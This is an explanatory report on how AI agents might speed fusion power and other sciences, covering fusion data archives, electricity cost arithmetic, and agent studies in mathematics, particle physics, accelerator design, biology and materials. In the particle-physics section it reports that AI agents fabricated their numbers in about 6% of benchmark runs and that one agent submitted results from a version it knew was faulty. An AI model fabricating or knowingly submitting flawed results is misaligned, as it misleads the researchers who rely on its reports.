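Many uses of AI in fusion depend on records of past experiments, most of which come from only about ten leading machines. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Britain that ran for 40 years until 2023, left an enormous archive. One of the 25 experts Griffin and colleagues interviewed called the archive a "stranded asset".

Most of JET's data is raw, and nobody has checked it. Scientists recorded many important details in logbooks, including which odd readings came from broken equipment. The data is also generally unavailable for commercial use, and opening it may require agreement from all the European partners that paid for or ran the machine. Researchers therefore train models on small, well-checked sets that may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand discharges. These sets are also less varied than they could be, because experiments are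 expensive and scientists tend to choose ones they expect to succeed.

Disruptions are sudden collapses of the plasma that can damage a tokamak. Models can already predict them accurately in data from past experiments, but predicting future ones on a more powerful machine, early enough to stop them, is still unsolved. A reactor can't go through thousands of disruptions to produce training data, so that data has to come from smaller machines.

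AI agents can shorten this delay more directly than any of the others. McIntosh's teams use them for what he calls "data archaeology", tracing old files to reconstruct how tokamaks operated. This helps because many of the scientists who understand the records are near retirement. Agents could also convert old records into the common data format that ITER has spent nearly 20 years developing, since they do well at coding jobs whose results can be checked. Griffin and colleagues want at least 30% of JET's experimental data opened by 2028. Agents could probably clean that much in time, but people would still have to sign the agreement to release it.

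ITER plans to go further and train a model on data from existing tokamaks to predict how its own machine will behave. Its engineers could rehearse discharges before running them and retrain the model after each day of experiments. That could save operating time after 2034, provided that what the model learned on smaller machines still holds for ITER, which has nearly ten times the volume of the largest existing tokamaks.

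### What would make the electricity cheaper?

Nobody has yet bought a commercial fusion plant, so any price per megawatt-hour depends on assumptions about the plant's cost and running time. According to Antena 3, industry insiders say that competition for investment is leading companies to make far too optimistic claims about how cheap the electricity will be.

Fuel is a small part of the cost of fusion power, so most of the price would go to repaying the money spent on construction. If a 400-megawatt plant cost $5 billion, including interest during construction, repaying that over 30 years at 7% would take about $403 million a year. A plant running 85% of the time would sell 2.98 million megawatt-hours a year, so the repayments alone would come to $135 per megawatt-hour. The $5 billion is a guess for illustration, and every extra billion would add $27 per megawatt-hour.

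| What changes | Repayment per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $135 |
| Design, assumed to be 15% of the price, becomes free | $115 |
| Construction takes five years instead of eight | $121 |
| The plant sells 10% more power | $123 |
| All three | $94 |
| The plant runs 60% of the time instead of 85% | $192 |

Even a perfect AI engineer could save no more on design than design's share of the plant's price. It would contribute more by designing a plant that takes less time to build, breaks down less often and sells more power. Griffin and colleagues note that fusion reactors are typically out of operation much of the time, and suggest using AI to predict breakdowns. In this example, a plant that ran 60% of the time would lose more than it could gain from all three improvements together.

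A fusion system's output can depend heavily on one component. Helion's Kirtley said that existing power electronics lose between 5% and 10% of the electricity passing through them, and that halving these losses could double a fusion system's output (reported in UA.News' *Helion receives $175M for semiconductors and $50M in investment*). If 100 units pass through the switches and 10 are lost, halving the loss saves 5, which doubles the output only if the machine was selling about 5 units to begin with. In that case, a better switch could halve the cost of each megawatt-hour, but one that lost 5 more units could leave nothing to sell.

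Cost overruns can cancel these savings. The European Court of Auditors found in 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's share of ITER had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion, as Feore reports. That 19% increase is more than the 15% that would be saved in the example if design cost nothing. ITER is an experiment run by 35 nations, which makes it unusually expensive to build, and a company building the same design repeatedly should do better.

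### Solar, storage and fission would get cheaper too

Fusion has to compete with the other power sources people can build by then. AI that designs better fusion magnets can also design better solar cells, batteries and fission reactors, and those industries already have products to improve.

Solar panels and batteries suit automated engineering well because a factory can make a new cell, test its efficiency the same day and try again. Manufacturers also make enormous numbers of identical units, which spreads the cost of each improvement. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. He found that such a system could double in size within weeks.

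Fusion would have trouble matching that rate. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and a plant like the one in the example sells about 3, so supplying 1% would take about 100 plants. Going from one plant to 100 takes nearly seven doublings, or about 20 years at one doubling every three years. Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, gave Blum a similar estimate, saying fusion will need a couple of decades to become a key player in the global power grid. If the breeding ratio were only 1.01, the shortage of tritium would stretch the doubling time to about 15 years, and reaching 100 plants would take about a century.

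Binder's estimate assumes robots that do not exist yet, and a solar-based grid needs storage and a lot of land. Fusion might keep an advantage over solar in dark winters, in crowded countries, or next to a data centre that needs steady power, but fission offers much the same advantages, and engineers have been running fission plants for decades. As a young technology, fusion has more room to improve, but it needs that improvement just to become a usable power source, while its competitors can use every gain to cut their prices.

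Cheaper rivals would make it harder for a fusion company to recover the cost of its first expensive plants. For most technologies, revenue from the expensive early versions pays for the cheaper later ones. Fusion research would still have value, even with cheaper rivals.

### Could AI compress years into weeks?

The claim that AI can turn years of work into weeks is modest for simulation. Tom Gibbs of Nvidia told the ITER workshop that surrogate models run between a thousand and a million times as fast as conventional plasma codes. At the lower figure, a year of continuous simulation would take under nine hours. Mumgaard expects his company's digital twin of SPARC to speed up the development of ARC, and it may well do so by helping engineers choose which experiments are worth running.

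People who expect superhuman AI make a much stronger claim. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks a vast population of AI agents would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. If she is right, a fusion plant would be an easy project. Epoch AI considers it quite plausible that AI will improve rapidly once it automates AI research, but it sees no estimates of how hard each technology would be to build, even for a very large number of excellent AI workers. It suggests choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and working out how long the job would take.

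How much sooner and cheaper AI could make fusion power depends on how much of the physical work it could avoid or run in parallel. A very capable AI might find a machine that works with materials engineers already understand, or design three prototypes to be built at the same time. With enough robots and money, people could also build several neutron sources instead of one. None of these ideas breaks a law of physics, so today's schedules may not be fixed. But each needs factories and robots that would take time to build, and the AI would be learning plasma physics from the data of about ten machines. ITER says its results "must be measured in reality, not inferred from software alone", though AI can shorten the path to them.

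### What each forecast would mean for fusion

The illustration gives quite different results for different versions of the automation forecast. The table assumes that coding is 30% of design time and that "desk work" means everything in the design stage.

| What AI takes over | Three cycles | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 years | 8 years |
| Coding | 10.7 years | 7.2 years |
| Most design tasks, ten times as fast | 8.2 years | 5.5 years |
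| All desk work, instantly | 7.8 years | 5.2 years |
| All desk work, while robots halve the physical work | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |

AI that only writes most of the code would help fusion modestly, saving perhaps one of the twelve years. Physicists would get better simulators, usable archives and control software sooner, and small teams could do work that now needs specialists. Much of this is already happening.

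AI that does most design tasks would matter more, but it would arrive too late for the machines now under construction. Suppliers have delivered ITER's large components, SPARC is nearly complete, and Commonwealth has started ordering materials for ARC. The first machines to benefit fully would be STEP and the plants that follow ARC. AI could plausibly save a few years on those, and more if the simulators become good enough to replace a prototype.

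If AI takes over whole desk jobs, the design stage almost disappears, but this saves only a few more months in the table. The real saving might be larger, because such AI could also handle purchasing, planning and most of the licensing paperwork. The number of cycles would then matter far more than the speed of each one, and that number would depend on how well SPARC and its successors match their simulations.

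The gains are large only when robots also speed up building and testing. Forecasts of that speedup are the least certain, and even with it some steps would take just as long. A steel sample in the Spanish accelerator would still need the same dose of neutrons, and a plant with a poor blanket would still need years to breed the fuel for the next plant.

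## Which other sciences would gain most from automated engineering?

Automated design would speed up fusion only so far, because so much of the work is physical. Other sciences depend on physical work to very different degrees. Three questions help predict how much a field would gain if AI agents took over its design and coding:

1. Can a computer check the result?
2. How long does one experiment take, and how much does it cost?
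3. Can researchers use the data that already exists?

The first two answers determine how long an agent must wait to learn whether an idea works. Good data can replace some experiments, either directly or through a surrogate model trained on it.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and Lean, the program that checked the first plasma counterexample, can verify any proof written in its language. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to test AI systems on unsolved problems. Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 for their mathematical interest and difficulty from the 652 that were still open in August 2026. An AI system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, without human help and with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

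Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3%). People and AI systems have since solved 17, according to Epoch AI (2026), but that count includes any solutions found without AI, so it doesn't measure the models' performance.

OpenAI's own results look far more impressive. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results from an internal version of Astra. The computing would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model, while Epoch AI's test allowed up to $20,400 for Astra's two solutions. The gap probably exists partly because OpenAI's figure leaves out failures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI tried other major problems without success and has not said how many. Epoch AI's problems may also be harder.

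Besides checking that the formal statements mean what they should, mathematicians still have to judge whether each result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Lean also doesn't check whether an idea is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI made a worse mistake in October 2025, when one of its vice presidents claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found solutions already in the literature.

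In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it has not released. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Experts will have to check those, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes research-level proofs as hard to confirm without expert review.

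### Particle physics

Particle physicists have no equivalent of Lean, but they do much of their work in software. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they decide which collisions to count, simulate how many their theory predicts, and compare the two numbers. One analysis can take a student or young researcher years.

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents analyze particle physics data. They gave the agents short prompts, each with a quantity to measure and the location of public data from ALEPH, an experiment on an earlier collider, or CMS, a current experiment. The agents planned the analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted a report, while other agents reviewed each stage. Each of the six analyses took roughly 10 hours.

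Physicists normally hide the most important data until they have settled their method, so that they can't steer the result towards what they expect. The agents followed this rule, trying their method on 10% of the hidden data and then waiting until a person allowed them to use the rest.

Eight of the nine values that the researchers could compare with published ones agreed to within two standard errors. The ninth, the width of the Z boson (a measure of how quickly the particle decays), was 3.4 standard errors too low because the agents had not fully corrected for collisions that their selection missed.

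Some of the agreement with published results means little. The agents measured one kind of Higgs boson decay at 1.20 ± 1.13 times the expected strength, compared with the published 1.01 ± 0.41, but their result is so uncertain that it is also consistent with no Higgs bosons at all. Their first answer was 0.34, which they corrected after finding a poor assumption about the background. They also wrote a faulty test of how well their model fitted the data, which made every fit look almost perfect until they replaced it.

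One analysis measured a pattern inside particle jets that nobody had previously measured in electron-positron collisions. Its novelty makes it the most interesting result and the hardest to check, so Moreno and colleagues call it a candidate for others to verify. They did not check all six analyses to the standard of their own publications.

Results were less favourable in a stricter test, *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had to reproduce ten predictions from four published searches at the collider using only public information. To pass a task, an agent had to match or beat the worst result that a physicist had achieved with Claude's help. Even the strongest agents passed only some of the tasks.

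The agents were better at getting the shape of a graph right than its height. The height depends on multiplying several numbers together. Suppose theory predicts 10 interesting collisions per unit of data, the experiment collected 35.9 units, a tenth of the particles decay in the right way, and a fifth of those pass the selection. The expected count is 10 × 35.9 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 7 collisions. An agent that leaves out the share of decays predicts 72, but its graph still has the right shape.

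Another AI model read the records of 364 runs and judged that the agents had fabricated their numbers in 6% of them, mostly in runs by smaller or cheaper models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did much better, but in one run Opus found and fixed an error, ran out of time, and submitted the numbers from the faulty version.

Faroughy and colleagues gave agents only two and a half hours and used slightly older models, which may explain part of the difference. But they ran every task three times, whereas Moreno and colleagues ran each analysis once. The two studies suggest that agents can carry out a whole analysis but can't yet be trusted to get it right without supervision.

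Physicists already use agents for narrower jobs with people in charge. The program SFitter combines many measurements to look for small departures from the standard theory, and adding a new analysis normally takes months. Diefenbacher, Plehn and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Re-Casting using Agentic Re-Simulations*, built agents that rerun the simulations, check the results and update the fit, while a physicist makes the key decisions. They describe today's agents as very efficient interfaces to specialist software, which still does the physics calculations.

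Particle physics can gain a lot even though none of this gets a new collider built sooner, because old experiments left a great deal of data, some of it public. The public data has gaps, though, such as missing calibrations, and often covers only part of what an experiment recorded.

### Designing an accelerator

Physicists can accurately simulate an electron's path through magnets, so accelerator design suits agents better than accelerator construction does. Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Brilliance*, describe an agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, that designs storage rings, where electrons circle through hundreds of magnets and give off bright X-rays for other scientists to use. A narrower, more orderly beam gives brighter X-rays, but a ring with magnets that produce such a beam tends to lose electrons whose position or energy is slightly off.

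The researchers asked for an 810-metre ring with an emittance, a measure of the beam's size and spread, of no more than 30 picometre-radians. It also had to keep electrons whose energy was up to 2% too high or too low. The agent soon found a design with an emittance of 17, but it lost too many electrons when the agent simulated their paths. The agent then revised the layout and settled on a design with an emittance of 26 that kept electrons with energy errors up to at least 2.4%.

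The agent produced the design in a little over three hours on a personal computer. Wan and colleagues say such designs typically take specialists years, but their request already specified which magnets to use and roughly where to put them. The agent also had written guidance from experts, without which the same model failed to meet the energy requirement. The design assumes perfect magnets, so it is an early step towards a machine.

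The agent gave up on a harder request, for an emittance below 10. After further advice from the scientists, it reached 6.5, but the ring lost electrons whose energy was only slightly more than 0.1% too high, so it would be useless as a light source.

The agent also worked with measurements from a real machine, the High Energy Photon Source in Beijing. It adjusted 3,204 numbers in a computer model until the model matched how the beam had responded to small changes in the magnets. Its estimate of the errors in the ring closely matched one that specialists had produced independently. This is the better evidence that agents can help run accelerators, because the data came from a working machine and the researchers could compare the result with the specialists' estimate.

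### Biology

Computers can check very little in biology, because nobody can simulate a whole cell accurately enough to replace the experiment. Experiments also have to wait for living things to grow. Human cells in a dish divide roughly once a day, so growing a thousand times as many takes about ten days, however quickly an agent designed the experiment. But biologists can run hundreds of small tests side by side, and agents could help them plan larger batches and analyse the results.

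Laboratory work also takes more than knowing what to do. In a randomised trial with AI models from mid-2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About four of those who could use AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did about five of those who couldn't (6.6%). With so few finishers, even a doubling of the success rate could have been due to chance, so the trial can't rule out a useful effect. It is also out of date, and it didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists. It does suggest that good advice doesn't quickly turn a beginner into a competent experimenter.

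Claims of discovery are also hard to assess, because it can be unclear how much people contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A full record of what the researchers typed would do much to settle the dispute over credit. Without it, the case is poor evidence of what an agent can discover alone.

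### Materials

Materials scientists can often make and measure a sample within a day or so, and robots can do much of the work. A self-driving laboratory runs this build-test cycle without people. Software chooses a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, instruments measure the product, and the software uses the result to choose the next recipe.

In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that their autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 that it attempted. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random, which the software had misidentified as new, ordered compounds. The A-Lab's researchers accepted that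 a person could analyse the measurements better, but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The robots worked quickly and the experiments were cheap, but the automatic check was unreliable. Speeding up the laboratory without fixing the check would only produce more wrong claims in the same time.

Simulations can help choose recipes if companies share the simulations. In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-4o, an old model, to a private simulation of how drug crystals form. When the task was to grow crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres, the model alone suggested cooling the mixture more slowly, but the agents with the simulation recommended cooling it faster. The researchers tested only five tasks, so this is weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows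 how much their advice can depend on a simulation that outsiders can't inspect.

### How the fields compare

Some fields have too little data for any amount of software to help much. Physicists can't run experiments on neutron stars, the dense remains of collapsed stars, and only a modest number of these stars give informative measurements. Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* that large sets of simulated stars don't create new observations.

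| Field | What a computer can check | One experiment | Existing data | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Every step of a formal proof | None needed | Mostly published | Very large |
| Particle physics | Simulations and earlier measurements, in part | Hours on old data, years for a new machine | Partly public, with gaps | Large in analysis, small in new machines |
| Accelerator design | The beam's behaviour, quite well | Years to build a ring | Good where a ring is running | Large in design and calibration |
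| Materials | Some properties, with errors | Often hours or days | Mixed, and often private | Moderate, and large if the checks improve |
| Biology | Little | Days to months, many at once | Very uneven | Moderate, and dependent on robots |
| Neutron stars | Whether a theory fits the measurements | Impossible | Scarce | Small |

The last column is a judgement. Mathematics should speed up most, but materials research could matter more outside science, because a better battery or superconductor has immediate uses. Cheap robots and a better automatic check would also change materials laboratories more than any others.

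Fusion ranks below materials science because its experiments take years and cost billions, and its best archive is hard to use. Fusion theory and the software for control and data analysis are exceptions. The new plasma equilibria show that the theory can advance almost as fast as mathematics.

### When scientists write their own tools

Agents let scientists who aren't programmers build software that used to need a specialist, as engineers at Proxima Fusion already do. They can also help outsiders use programs made for experts. Diefenbacher and colleagues first released SFitter to the public more than 20 years after its development began, together with its agents, so that more people could use it. New users are less likely to notice when it goes wrong, so the researchers tested the agents on errors that produce no warning.

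Diefenbacher and colleagues are not sure that using commercial AI to speed up a physicist's work counts as physics research, and they submitted their paper to a physics software journal.

The change will affect students most. Moreno and colleagues argue that writing analysis code takes up much of a student's time and, after an initial period, teaches little physics. They want students to spend more time choosing questions and judging results, but they also insist that students learn to program well enough to read and check an agent's work. These aims may conflict, because today's experts learned to spot suspicious results partly by producing many bad ones themselves, and nobody has shown that reading an agent's code teaches the same skill.

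Agents also produce results faster than people can review them, as they do in software. Suppose that a quarter of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have no formal proof and that an expert needs two weeks to check each one. One person would need about 360 weeks, or roughly eight years of work, to check them. Only a few people may be qualified to check any given manuscript, so adding reviewers from other fields wouldn't help much.

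Automated reviewers can reduce the load. In the analysis of particle jets, one found that a draft greatly overstated its evidence against existing simulations, which led to a correction. But models have probably learned little about the mistakes that experienced reviewers see most often, because large physics collaborations keep their internal reviews private. Moreno and colleagues say an analysis with a hidden error is arguably more dangerous than no analysis, because people will trust it.

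Mathematicians can use Lean to do much of the work of checking proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the labour of checking ordinary proofs as a reason for requiring formal ones.

Physicists could get part of the same benefit by checking their tools once instead of checking every result. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists about thirty agent systems in the field. Many of them write new code for each job, and somebody has to verify it every time, often without an easy independent test. Menzo and colleagues propose turning established steps into tested, numbered tools that any agent can call. Reviewers would then need to check only whether the agent chose the right tools and combined them correctly. Errors could still occur when tools are combined, because two correct tools may use different units or definitions,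 and particle physicists don't yet have a shared system that would warn an agent about the mismatch.
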